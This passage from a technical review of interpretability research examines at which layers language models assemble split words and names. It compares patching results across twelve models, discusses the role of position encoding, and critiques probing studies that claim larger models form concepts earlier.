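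The most direct evidence that assembled vectors work as words in running text comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who extended the vocabulary of Llama-2-7B. For each split word that Patchscopes could recover, they took the vector from the earliest layer that worked, converted it to the format of the input and output tables and added it as a new entry. After a short training run that adjusted only the new entries, the model predicted 51.9% of tokens in Wikipedia text correctly, against 52.2% with the original vocabulary. When they instead built each entry by averaging the vectors of the word's tokens, the model predicted 47.3% correctly. The experiment doesn't cover the words that Patchscopes missed, which were 84% of the words tried in Arabic.

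### Words that fail to assemble

The splits `ad` + `vanced` and `advance` + `d` contain the same letters, and in both the last position has access to all of them. As the previous section described, the model treats the first as "advanced" but continues the second as if `d` began a new word. Busigin and Pinter give further examples. After `med` + `ian` (canonicity 0.92), one of the model's top predictions is "income", as after "median". After `media` + `n` (0.26), its top prediction is `ation`, which would make "nation". After `show` + `n`, it predicts `ights`, which would make "nights".

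In these failures, the first token is itself a word, and the model seems to put a word boundary after it. That can't be the whole explanation, because `cr` + `ied` also fails (0.29) and `cr` is not a word.

`advance` + `d` does not become "advanced" at any layer, so a study has to decide how to count such cases, and the choice can greatly affect comparisons of model size. Suppose that two models assemble words at the same layers, but the larger one succeeds with 80% of words and the smaller one with 60%. The larger model's curve will be higher at every layer once assembly has begun, and it will cross a fixed level such as 50% sooner, so the larger model will look faster even though it has only assembled more words. A study can avoid this error by comparing the models only on words that both assemble. It can also divide each curve by its own maximum, but this is less reliable because the additional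 words may be harder and take more layers.

### Names recognized before the last token

The main versions of all five tests read the last token. If a model already recognizes "The Eiffel Tower" at `iff`, as Feucht and colleagues think possible, it need not combine the pieces at `Tower`, because attention could copy a finished representation from an earlier position. The layer found at `Tower` would then show when the model copied the name, not when it assembled it. Recognizing the name at `iff` might also have taken more layers than copying it took at `Tower`.

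It is unclear how often models assemble a word or name before its last token. Gomes found almost no idiom processing before the last token. Only one of the eight idioms, "a piece of cake", involved an attention head at an earlier position, and "piece of" can continue in many other ways. The weak erasure at the first and middle tokens of names also suggests that models usually assemble them at the last token. But a larger model that has learned more names might recognize more of them before the last token, and tests at the last token would not count this as earlier assembly.

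### Idioms with two meanings

"Break a leg" raises a different problem because it can also be read literally. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, studied 245 such idioms in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so" and compared the probabilities of continuations that fit dying, such as "old" or "sick", with those that fit kicking, such as "angry".

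They then replaced the output of attention or of the MLP at the idiom's tokens, one layer at a time, with its average over all the sentences. In Layers 0 to 3, this made the figurative continuations less likely and the literal ones more likely. Replacing the attention output had the largest effect in Layer 1, where the total probability of the figurative continuations fell by 0.30 and that of the literal ones rose by 0.16. From Layer 4 on, the replacements had hardly any effect. By the criterion of use, the model has therefore computed the figurative meaning within about four layers.

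However, Oh and colleagues found that an idiom's literal meaning still reached the final prediction directly from the idiom's tokens, while the figurative meaning travelled mainly through the next word, "because". A test that requires the whole to replace its parts would never count such an idiom as assembled, even though the model had retrieved the figurative meaning early. This conflict rarely arises for ordinary split words, since `ort` and `he` contribute no meaning of their own to "northeastern". Results for idioms and split words should therefore be averaged separately.

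### Vocabulary size and the choice of words

The erasure score finds few of the words that a model presumably assembles, so a miss is almost no evidence about whether the model assembled a word. In 500 Wikipedia articles, Feucht and colleagues recovered about 1,800 sequences from Llama-2-7B. Of these, 44.9% were words or names split into several tokens, but they made up less than 2% of all such words and names in the text. Some of the other sequences may be real units that aren't words or names, but there is no independent list to check them against.

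In Llama-3-8B, the same articles yielded only about 900 sequences, and 5% of them were words or names. Many were phrases, such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". Feucht and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of Llama-3's vocabulary, which is four times as large, so the sequences left to assemble are more often phrases or bits of code.

This explains why the list contains fewer words, but not why the method found a smaller share of the words that Llama-3 splits, about 0.1% compared with 1.6% for Llama-2. The words that Llama-3 splits are probably rarer than those that Llama-2 splits. The Llama-3 probes may also be worse, because Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on about 428,000 tokens, which is 13 examples per vocabulary entry for Llama-2 but only 3 for Llama-3. Either factor could lower the share even if the two models assembled words in the same way.

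Vocabulary also affects Patchscopes. Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency in the training data mattered more for reproducing it than its number of tokens. A larger vocabulary leaves fewer frequent words split, so the remaining split words should be harder on average. Yet Llama-3-8B and Yi-6B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, both recovered a larger share of their split words than Llama-2-7B did. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that greater model capacity may be responsible, but Yi-6B is smaller than Llama-2-7B, so differences in training or vocabulary are at least as likely. The curves had a similar overall shape in all the models they tested.

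Patching avoids the problem of rare words by excluding them, since canonicity covers only words that are also single tokens. The Llama-2 tokenizer keeps 8,933 of Busigin and Pinter's candidate words whole, or 2.6%. These are mostly common words that the model rarely receives in pieces. The model might assemble them unusually early because it has learned them so well, or unusually late because it was trained so little on the split forms. The Layer 2 result therefore may not apply to a name like "Mandelbrot", which is always split. The fairest test set for comparing models with different tokenizers would be the words that all the tokenizers split at the same places, but there will be fewer of these the more the vocabularies differ.

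## Patching split words in twelve models

Busigin and Pinter repeated their patching experiment in twelve models from eight families, with 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. They used the same test on every model, which avoids the largest source of disagreement between the studies of Llama-2-7B. In the three families with more than one size, the larger model never assembled words at a lower layer number, but it usually assembled them earlier relative to its total number of layers.

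### One test for every model

Busigin and Pinter used the same procedure that gave Layer 2 for Llama-2-7B. They copied the last token's residual stream from a successful split, such as `po` + `or`, into a failed one, such as `err` + `or`, one layer at a time. The 80% depth is the first layer at which this copying closes at least 80% of the canonicity gap.

The copied vector is placed in a run that still contains the wrong first token, `err`. If later layers continue to read from that token, they will move the vector away from "poor" again. The 80% depth therefore shows where a model has nearly finished using the first token, which may be well after the layer where it started.

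The table gives the 80% depth for words of two, three and four tokens. In the longer words, only the first token differs between the two runs. Layers are numbered from zero. The table also lists position encoding, the scheme that supplies token order, because it separates the models much better than size does.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Position encoding | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
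|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 6.0 billion | 28 | RoPE | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | 26 | RoPE | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0 billion | 32 | RoPE | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 24 | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 16 | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 32 | RoPE | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 7.1 billion | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
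| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 24 | Learned absolute | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT2-Large | 774 million | 36 | Learned absolute | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | Learned absolute | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 24 | Learned absolute | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | 32 | Learned absolute | 10 | 13 | 14 |

### Three size series, measured both ways

The three Pythia models have the same 80% depth at every word length, although the largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. In the OPT series, the larger model finishes three layers later at every length. GPT2-XL finishes at the same layer as GPT2-Large on two-token words, one layer later on three-token words, and two layers later on four-token words. These series contain five pairs of a smaller and a larger model. Across the three word lengths, the larger model finishes at the same layer in ten of the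 fifteen comparisons and at a later layer in five.

Relative depth gives a different answer. For two-token words, the Pythia models come out at

410M: 3 / 24 = 12.5%

1B: 3 / 16 = 18.8%

6.9B: 3 / 32 = 9.4%

The same division for all three series gives:

| Model | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 12.5% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 18.8% | 31.3% | 37.5% |
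| Pythia-6.9B | 9.4% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 29.2% | 41.7% | 45.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 31.3% | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| GPT2-Large | 19.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 14.6% | 29.2% | 35.4% |

The larger model is now earlier in eleven of the fifteen comparisons. The exceptions are Pythia-1B, which is later than Pythia-410M at every length, and OPT-6.7B on two-token words. Counting layers from one would raise every figure but would not change the order within any series.

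The Pythia percentages differ only because the models have different numbers of layers. Pythia-1B looks slow because it is shallow.

In each family, the largest model tested has a third more layers than the smallest. If assembly took a fixed share of the network, the 80% depth would also rise by a third. That fits OPT well, since the depths of OPT-1.3B would become 9.3, 13.3 and 14.7, and those of OPT-6.7B are 10, 13 and 14. It doesn't fit Pythia, where the depths would rise from 3, 5 and 6 to 4, 6.7 and 8 but don't rise at all. GPT2 falls between the two. The depths of GPT2-XL would be 9.3, 17.3 and 20, but they are 7, 14 and 17, which is closer to those of GPT2-Large. Each pattern appears in only one family, so it is hard to say which is typical. Pythia may be the better guide to recent open models, because it is the only one of the three that uses RoPE, as most of them do.

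The 80% depth is a whole number of layers, so it could hide small differences between model sizes. Busigin and Pinter also report how much of the gap a patch after Layer 1 closes for two-token words. In the Pythia series, it closes 74.0% in the 410M model, 59.9% in the 1B model and 62.2% in the 6.9B model. In OPT, it closes 25.8% in the smaller model and 15.7% in the larger, and in both GPT-2 models it closes 2.3%. If the threshold were 70%, Pythia-410M would reach it by Layer 1 and the two larger Pythia models would not. The tie at Layer 3 therefore depends on the threshold, but there is no sign in these percentages that larger models need fewer layers.

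Among the RoPE models, the number of layers needed for two-token words seems to depend on the model's family rather than its size. Pythia-6.9B needs three layers, as do the much smaller Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, while Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-J-6B need one or two. It is unclear why. Pythia's parallel layers, in which the MLP cannot use the same layer's attention output, do not seem to explain the difference, because GPT-J also has parallel layers and needs the fewest layers of any model in the table.

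### Position encoding

The three schemes in the table supply the order of the tokens in different ways, and *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes them in a common notation. Learned absolute encoding adds a vector to each token's vector at the input, using a different vector for each position. The other two act inside attention, where a score compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from an earlier one. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the score, proportional to the distance between the positions. RoPE rotates the query and the key by angles that depend on their positions, so the score depends on the distance between the positions.

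Layer number divides the models by position encoding without exception. The six RoPE models need 1–3 layers for two-token words, while the five learned-absolute models need 5–10. For four-token words, the RoPE models need 5–6 layers and the learned-absolute models 11–17, so the gap grows with word length. Size can't explain this division, because the RoPE models range from 410 million to 7.0 billion parameters and the learned-absolute models from 774 million to 6.7 billion.

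Some pairs of models come fairly close to isolating the effect of position encoding. Pythia-1B and GPT-Neo-1.3B have the same width and were trained on the same text, the Pile. Pythia-1B has an 80% depth of 3 for two-token words and 6 for four-token words, while GPT-Neo-1.3B has depths of 5 and 11. GPT-J-6B and OPT-6.7B share a tokenizer and a width and are similar in size, but the depth for two-token words is 1 in GPT-J-6B and 10 in OPT-6.7B.

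Two further patches confirm that the whole process takes more layers in the learned-absolute models. In the first, Busigin and Pinter copied the first token's vector from the successful run into the failed run, which helps only while the last token still has to read from the first. It stopped helping by about Layers 1 to 3 in the RoPE models but kept helping through Layers 5 to 8 in the learned-absolute ones. In the second, they copied one MLP's output at the last token from the failed run into the successful run. The damage was greatest at Layers 1 to 4 in the RoPE models and occurred mostly between Layers 5 and 12 in the learned-absolute ones. In every model, the attention step came before the MLP step.

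Position encoding is partly confounded with the age of the models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, while the RoPE models in the table date from 2021 to 2024, and training methods changed a lot over those years. Age alone doesn't explain the pattern, because OPT came out a year after GPT-J and is much slower. A more serious problem is that models from one family are not independent. Leaving out BLOOM, there are four RoPE families and three learned-absolute ones. If position encoding had no effect, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that all four RoPE families ranked ahead of the other three. That is fairly strong evidence of a real difference, but it comes from only seven families, and any other difference between the two groups would explain the result equally well.

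The division also disappears when one measures by relative depth. GPT2-XL, with 48 layers, then assembles words earlier than Pythia-1B, with 16, at all three word lengths: 14.6% against 18.8%, 29.2% against 31.3%, and 35.4% against 37.5%. Busigin and Pinter's conclusion that position encoding alone separates the models therefore applies to the number of layers, but not to relative depth.

BLOOM fits the explanation least well. Its position method, ALiBi, gives attention direct access to relative distance, as RoPE does, and for two-token words a patch after Layer 1 closes 51.0% of the gap, about as much as in Gemma-2-2B. But its 80% depth for four-token words is 17, the same as GPT2-XL's. That is 57% of the way through the network, the deepest relative position in the table. Busigin and Pinter suggest that ALiBi encodes relative position less sharply than RoPE. The form of ALiBi's penalty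 supports this. The penalty is zero at the current token and grows with distance, so position alone always gives the current token a higher score than the one before it. Although ALiBi can favour near tokens over distant ones, attention must also use the tokens' content to single out the preceding token.

### Does the proposed reason hold up?

Busigin and Pinter suggest that a RoPE head in an early layer can attend sharply from the second token to the first, and so transfer the information in one step. A model with learned absolute position embeddings would first have to compute relative position from the two absolute positions, which would spread the transfer over several layers. They note that this explanation fits all twelve models but that they have not tested it.

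Other research supports the part about RoPE. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that a single RoPE head can attend to the preceding token as sharply as desired, for texts up to any fixed length. The idea is to give every position the same key and to make the query equal to that key, turned by one token's worth of rotation. For a pair of coordinates that rotates by g radians per token, the score at distance d is then proportional to

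cos(g(d − 1))

With g = 1, the fastest rotation in the standard design, this value is 1 for the preceding token and 0.54 for both the current token and the one two places back. Longer query and key vectors magnify the difference, and slower rotations rule out distant tokens where the fast rotation returns to nearly the same angle. Barbero and colleagues found a head that behaves this way in the first layer of Gemma 7B. They also proved that a head with no position encoding cannot do this, but the proof doesn't cover learned absolute encoding.

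One layer of attention can also find the preceding token with learned absolute encoding, because a head can learn to match each position's vector with the vector for the position before it. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, trained small models with two attention layers and no MLPs on sequences that each followed their own random rule about which token comes next. To predict well, a model had to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In such a model, a first-layer head normally records which token came before each position, and a second-layer head uses that record. The models with absolute encoding learned this, and did so in fewer training steps than the RoPE models (600 against about 940, five runs each). So the need to recover relative position doesn't by itself force a model to use several layers.

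The preference for nearby tokens in GPT-2's first layer supports the same conclusion. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* confirmed this preference on web text for head 7, where most of the attention from position 500 went to the last few tokens. However, favouring several nearby tokens is less precise than picking out one.

A narrower version of the explanation may still hold. To assemble words, a model has to attend from `or` back to `po` in `po` + `or`, but not from a complete word to the token before it. How strongly a head attends to the previous position should therefore depend on the current token. *CRoPE* (2026), which proposes a leaner form of RoPE, argues that a single layer with absolute encoding can't make attention to a relative position depend on the token in this way. In GPT-2, which uses absolute encoding, none of the six terms in the formula for attention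 scores combines the current token with both positions, as a rule like "from this token, look one place back" would require. RoPE scores combine all three. A model with absolute encoding can still approximate the rule by adding a preference for nearby tokens to a preference for tokens likely to pair with the current one, as GPT-2's first layer roughly does.

The best controlled evidence comes from Gu and colleagues, who trained six-layer models that differed only in position encoding. The models had to find two trigger words in a random sequence and classify the distance between them, which requires combining content with position. The RoPE model learned fastest and was the most accurate, followed by the model with absolute position encoding, while the ALiBi model did poorly. Zeroing one head in the first layer of the RoPE model cut accuracy by about 60%, and removing any other head had almost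 no effect. When Gu and colleagues added absolute position vectors to the RoPE model, the work was no longer concentrated in one first-layer head but became concentrated in deeper layers. This is close to what Busigin and Pinter's account predicts. But measuring a distance is a different task from assembling a word, and a six-layer model has few layers for a process that takes ten in OPT-6.7B.

Evidence from attention heads in published models is harder to interpret. Li found important previous-token heads in Layer 4 of the smallest GPT-2, Layer 5 of Pythia-410M and Layer 1 of Pythia-1.4B, and the strongest one in Llama-3-8B in Layer 0. If these heads assembled words, Pythia-410M should be no faster than GPT-2, and the larger Pythia model should be faster than the smaller one. But Pythia-410M reaches its 80% depth for two-token words at Layer 3, two layers before that head, so other heads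 must assemble the words in that model. The difference between the two Pythia models may also be due to chance, since Trott found that the position of such heads varies between training runs of the same model.

A direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in position encoding and measure the 80% depth in both. Position encoding and depth are strongly correlated, but the plausible cause will remain unconfirmed until someone does this.

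### Sources of error in the comparison

Busigin and Pinter kept only pairs in which the successful and the failed split differed in canonicity by more than a minimum amount. They set this minimum separately for each model because the usual spread of similarities differs between models. It ranges from 0.05 in GPT-Neo-1.3B to 0.30 in Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and BLOOM-7B1. When the minimum is low, closing 80% of the gap can mean a very small change in similarity. Differences in the minimum probably don't explain the effect of position encoding, since GPT-J-6B, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and GPT2-Large all have a minimum of 0.15, and their depths for two-token words are 1, 3, 3 and 7. They also can't explain why the larger OPT model is slower, because both OPT models have a minimum of 0.20. They could affect the size comparison in the other two series, because Pythia-6.9B has a lower minimum than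 the smaller Pythia models and GPT2-XL has a higher one than GPT2-Large.

The models in a series are also not tested on exactly the same pairs. For all three Pythia models, the selection starts from the same 8,651 single-token words, but the number of two-token pairs that pass falls from 8,983 in the 410M model to 7,499 in the 6.9B model. A larger model may handle splits that a smaller one can't, which changes the pairs available for comparison. Restricting the test to pairs that qualify in every model of a series would remove this problem with little downside.

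The patching experiments also used isolated words, with only a start marker before them, which could put the GPT-2 models at a disadvantage. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, the first token's position vector in the smallest GPT-2 has an unusually high variance, which draws attention to that token. The preference for nearby tokens outweighs this pull in long texts but may not in an input of three tokens, where the last token may attend more to the start marker and less to the first half of the word. If so, GPT-2 could assemble words in fewer layers in ordinary text than the table suggests. Busigin and Pinter's probe for successful splits levels off at about the same layers for words in Wikipedia sentences as for isolated words, which is evidence against a large distortion. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and they did not repeat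 the patching in context.

The depths may also differ in languages other than English, the only one tested. In languages whose words are usually split into many tokens, a model gets far more training in assembling them.

The test's largest gap is in model size. It includes one trained model of each size, and no series has more than three sizes or exceeds 6.9 billion parameters. Many current models are tens or hundreds of times larger. Nobody appears to have measured the 80% depth in a larger model since Busigin and Pinter published their results in June 2026.

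The nearest comparison in somewhat larger models is *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, in which Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model the two halves of a word separately, added the resulting vectors, and fitted a linear map from these sums to the vectors of the whole words. At each layer, they then checked how often the mapped sum was closest to the right word among words left out of the fitting. In Aya-expanse-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the match was good even in late layers. In Falcon-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it was good in early layers and fell later. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was moderate at the input and dropped almost immediately, but when the models received both halves together, the match was also good in the Llama models' middle layers.

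All six models use RoPE, so models of similar size with the same kind of position encoding can still differ considerably in how they represent the parts of a word. Treating the RoPE models in the patching study as interchangeable is therefore risky. But Peng and colleagues added the vectors of both halves of the word instead of following the last token, so their curves don't show at which layer a model has assembled it.

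## Probing models of different sizes

Probing takes less compute than patching, so probing studies cover more model sizes. Probes generally recover more words, names and facts from larger models, but this doesn't show that larger models assemble words in fewer layers. Most of these studies measure something that happens after assembly, and the study that measures assembly most directly compares sizes mainly by how many words the models recover.

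### Recovering words from single characters

The study closest to the question is *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* by Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They gave instruction-tuned models text split into single characters, so that "natural" became seven tokens instead of one. At every layer, they counted how many of the usual tokens they could find in the model's vectors.

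To do this, they applied the logit lens at each character and kept the five best matches. Let T be the set of different tokens in the normal version of the text, and P the set of all tokens among the five best matches at any character in a given layer. The recovery score of that layer is

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

or the share of the normal tokens that turn up somewhere. This is more lenient than Kaplan and colleagues' test in Llama-2-7B, where the whole word had to be the single best match at its last token.

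This lenient scoring can count a word as recovered when the model has only predicted it, because late layers prepare the prediction of the next token. After "natural", for example, a model may predict "gas" before it has received any letter of that word. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis and counted a word only if it appeared at one of its own characters. The scores fell slightly, but the curves kept their shapes.

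The table gives the range over four sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Highest recovery score in any layer | Accuracy with normal tokens | Points lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8% | 80.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.4–75.5% | 85.3–95.6% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7–73.6% | 73.9–88.6% | 30.8–35.8 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the recovery score rises quickly in the early layers and stays high. In the other two models, about a quarter of the tokens become recoverable in the early layers, and most of the rest only in the middle to late layers, where the score rises sharply. Judging by where each curve levels off, the largest of the three models would seem to assemble words much earlier than the others.

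A removal test suggests otherwise. If h is the vector at one of a word's characters and w is the word's entry in the output table, Yang and colleagues replaced h with

h − (h · w) w

which removes the component of h that points towards the word, provided that w has length 1. They did this at all of the word's characters, from a chosen layer through to the last one, and measured how well the model still answered the questions. Accuracy dropped substantially in all three models if the removal began in the early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, removal that began after the second rise had little effect.

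Starting the removal earlier also removes the word from more layers, so some of the difference would appear even if all layers mattered equally. The weak effect of late removal is more informative, because it shows that by the time most words become readable in these two models, the models hardly depend on them in that form. They must have used the words earlier, when the logit lens could detect only a quarter of them, so the second rise is a poor guide to when assembly happens.

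Yang and colleagues also blocked attention between characters of the same word. Accuracy fell substantially when the block began in the early layers, and much less when it began later. Blocking only the first five layers lowered the recovery scores in all three models. In one example, they asked for the capital of France and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, and the next most likely answers were "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model apparently still identified the question as one about a capital, but no longer reliably identified the country.

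Like the patching experiments, these results suggest that models exchange information between the pieces of a word in their early layers. They can't be used to rank the three models, though, because Yang and colleagues blocked the same five layers in each.

### Does recovery start earlier in larger models?

Yang and colleagues also compared model sizes within two families. In Qwen2.5, recovery is stronger in the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter models than in the 1.5-billion one. In Gemma-2, the 9-billion-parameter model has much stronger recovery in its early layers than the 2-billion one and is more robust to text split into single characters.

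The Gemma result is the best evidence from probing that larger models assemble words earlier. But the score is an average over all words, so the larger model may score higher in early layers only because it recovers words that the smaller model doesn't assemble from single characters at any layer.

The patching results make this explanation more plausible than faster assembly. Gemma-2-2B reached its 80% depth for two-token words at Layer 2, counting from zero, so a larger model has little room to be faster on easy splits. Words split into single characters are much harder, and the smaller model may fail on more of them. Gemma-2-2B also has 26 layers while Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the same early layer is at a smaller relative depth in the larger model.

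Within the Gemma family, early recovery goes together with robustness, but this is a single pair of models, and the larger one is better at many things that could help with unusual text. The relationship does not hold across families. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the highest recovery score is 75.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and 72.2% in Llama-3.2-3B, and both curves rise in two steps, but Qwen2.5-7B loses 2.3 points of accuracy on single characters while Llama-3.2-3B loses 35.8. Gemma-2-9B recovers 96.8% of the tokens but loses 3.5 points, slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B.

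Yang and colleagues likewise note that models with similar recovery can differ greatly in robustness. They examined design choices, such as whether a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, and found none that explained the differences between families. Qwen2.5-7B may represent many assembled words in a form that the logit lens can't decode, or Llama-3.2-3B may assemble words but make poor use of them. Either way, the recovery score is a doubtful way to compare families, and comparisons within one family are safer.

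### Names read from a single vector

Names show a similar pattern. Morand and colleagues trained models to write out a name from its last-token vector, and compared six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The larger models reproduced more names, but vectors from the middle layers worked best in all six. The middle is around layer 6 of 12 in Pythia-160M and around layer 16 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. The best layer therefore seems to stay at about the same relative depth while its number rises with model size.

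However, the best layer for writing out a name may come well after the model has assembled it, and some of the success doesn't depend on assembly. Morand and colleagues gave Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 32 layers, only the table entry of a name's last token, which contains nothing about the other tokens. Phi-2 still reproduced 33% of the names exactly, compared with 64% from the best layer. Only 13% of the names are single tokens in Pythia's tokenizer, whose vocabulary is similar in size to Phi-2's, so Phi-2 must have guessed many of the others from their endings. A larger model that has memorized more names can probably guess more of them this way, which would raise its score both at the table entry and at every layer.

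Morand and colleagues also looked for the layer where Phi-2 completes a name. They zeroed the output of one attention or MLP component at a time and measured how much the name's vector changed. Only components in the first layer had a noticeable effect, and the researchers concluded that there is no clear point of completion. This fits reasonably well with Busigin and Pinter's finding that removing a single MLP after the first few layers of Llama-2-7B did little damage. Several later components may do overlapping work, which would explain why removing any one of them changes little. If so, a range of layers would describe the assembly process better than a single layer.

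In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested larger models than anyone else discussed here. They trained linear probes to read the location of a place, or the date of a person or work, from the last token of its name. The models came from the Pythia and Llama-2 series, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. The probes became more accurate through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and they were more accurate in larger models. Half of the network is 16 layers in Llama-2-7B but 40 in Llama-2-70B, so the larger model reaches its best representation of a place at a later layer.

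This result suggests that retrieving facts takes more layers in deeper networks, but it doesn't measure assembly either. A model can put together "Timbuktu" in a few layers and then take many more to retrieve where it is. The patching results for Pythia suggest that assembly does not take more layers in deeper networks.

### The claim that larger models understand concepts earlier

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) make a more general claim in *Exploring Concept Depth*, writing that "larger models grasp the concepts earlier and better." They trained a linear probe at every layer of two Gemma, two Llama-2 and five Qwen models, which have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each probe to answer a yes-or-no question about a whole text, such as whether a city is in the stated country, whether a headline is sarcastic or whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave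 it alone.

"Earlier" refers to what they call the converging point, the relative depth at which accuracy stops improving. If αᵢ is the accuracy at layer i of a model with d layers, they define it as

C = max { i / d : |αᵢ / αᵢ₋₁ − 1| < 0.03 }

Taken literally, this formula gives the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. Most accuracy curves are nearly flat at the end, so this would usually be the final layer, which is 17/18 = 94% for Gemma-2B and 39/40 = 98% for Llama-2-13B. Jin and colleagues must have used a different rule for their results, probably taking the layer from which accuracy stays roughly flat.

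Jin and colleagues report that the converging point comes at a smaller relative depth in larger models on tasks where accuracy improves a lot between layers. On the coin task, however, larger Qwen models converge later, and on movie reviews the converging point moves up and down as models get larger. They also found exceptions in the Gemma family.

For a more direct check, the table shows their accuracy figures for three tasks a quarter of the way through the network. In the Counterfact task, the probe judges factual claims, many of them false.

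| Model | Layers completed at 25% depth | City locations | Counterfact | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 4–5 of 18 | 94.0% | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 7 of 28 | 95.0% | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8 of 32 | 93.0% | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 of 40 | 98.5% | 76.3% | 53.0% |

At this depth, the larger model in each family does better than the smaller one on the two factual tasks and worse on coin flips. In Gemma, its lead on the factual tasks is only one or two points. The larger models have also completed more layers by then (ten instead of eight for Llama-2), so a small lead at equal relative depth is compatible with both models needing the same number of layers, or even with the larger one needing more.

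On a set of common-knowledge claims, the probe at 25% depth has almost the same AUROC in Gemma-2B (0.683) and Gemma-7B (0.687), although it is right more often in Gemma-7B (71.9% of the time, against 63.7%). The difference in accuracy seems to come from the two test sets having different proportions of yes and no answers. After the first layer, the AUROC was 0.61 in both models, but the probe was right 73.7% of the time in Gemma-7B, where it almost never chose the rarer answer, and 58.2% of the time in Gemma-2B, where it chose both answers regularly.

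To judge that "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" is false, a model has to recognize both names, recall where Zagreb is and compare the two countries. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones by some layer, the model has probably assembled most of the names by then. The city task therefore puts the latest possible layer for assembly at about the eighth in Llama-2-7B. This is consistent with the patching result of Layer 2 for two-token words, but much less precise. A model that is better at recalling or comparing facts could also pass the test at an earlier layer, even if it assembles names in the same way.

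Other tasks barely require a model to combine tokens. Probes already recognized hateful tweets with 72–74% accuracy after the first layer of the Gemma and Llama-2 models, presumably because many of these tweets can be identified from single words or fragments. Early accuracy on this task is therefore weak evidence of when a model joins the tokens of a word.

Jin and colleagues also found that models of about seven billion parameters from different families reach similar peak accuracies but can converge at very different depths. Peng and colleagues compared how six models combine the halves of words, and found large differences between families at nearly equal size. When a comparison includes several families, an apparent trend with size could easily reflect which families the large models came from.

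### Concept directions and the choice of layer

The most extensive recent comparison across sizes gives no support to a simple trend. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, examined 17 concepts, including negation, deception and urgency, in models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry took sentences that express it and similar sentences that don't, averaged the last-token vectors of each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is the concept's direction u at that layer. Its rotation from one layer to the next is

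ω = 1 − |uₗ · uₗ₋₁|

which is 0 if the direction stays the same and 1 if it turns by a right angle. Henry looked for the layer after a stretch of rotation where the direction settles, and called it the handoff layer.

The first version, from May 2026, covered 23 models and reported that probe quality improves with size. A probe from the handoff layer was better than one from the layer with the clearest separation in 47% of cases for models below 500 million parameters, 71% for those between 500 million and 3 billion, and 70% for larger ones. In the revised version, from August 2026, which covers 29 models, the figures are 47%, 80% and 72%. The middle group is now clearly the best, and the smallest models range from 6% to 88%. The logarithm of model size correlates only weakly (0.34) with how often the handoff-layer probe was better. Henry withdrew the earlier conclusion, writing, "We therefore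 make no scale claim."

The results in the revised version also depend heavily on how the handoff layer is defined. A concept usually goes through more than one stretch of rotation, with an average of 2.2 handoff layers per concept and model. Where there are several, the shallowest is on average at about 36% of the network's depth and the deepest at about 96%. In the Pythia series, the average relative depth falls with model size if the shallowest handoff layer is used but rises under two other ways of choosing it, though none of these trends is steady.

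These concepts are properties of whole sentences, so their directions settle long after the model has assembled the words. Henry's results therefore don't contradict Yang and colleagues' finding for Gemma, but they do show that the conclusion can depend on the convention used to choose a layer. A researcher who used only the shallowest handoff layer could have reported that larger Pythia models form concepts earlier, when another convention could have led to the opposite conclusion from the same recordings.

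It is also unclear whether the handoff layer marks a special event. Henry removed the concept's direction at the handoff layer and, for comparison, at layers chosen only for their similar depth. Removal at the handoff layer had the larger effect in 263 of 493 cases (53%), close to chance.

### Why a better score need not mean earlier assembly

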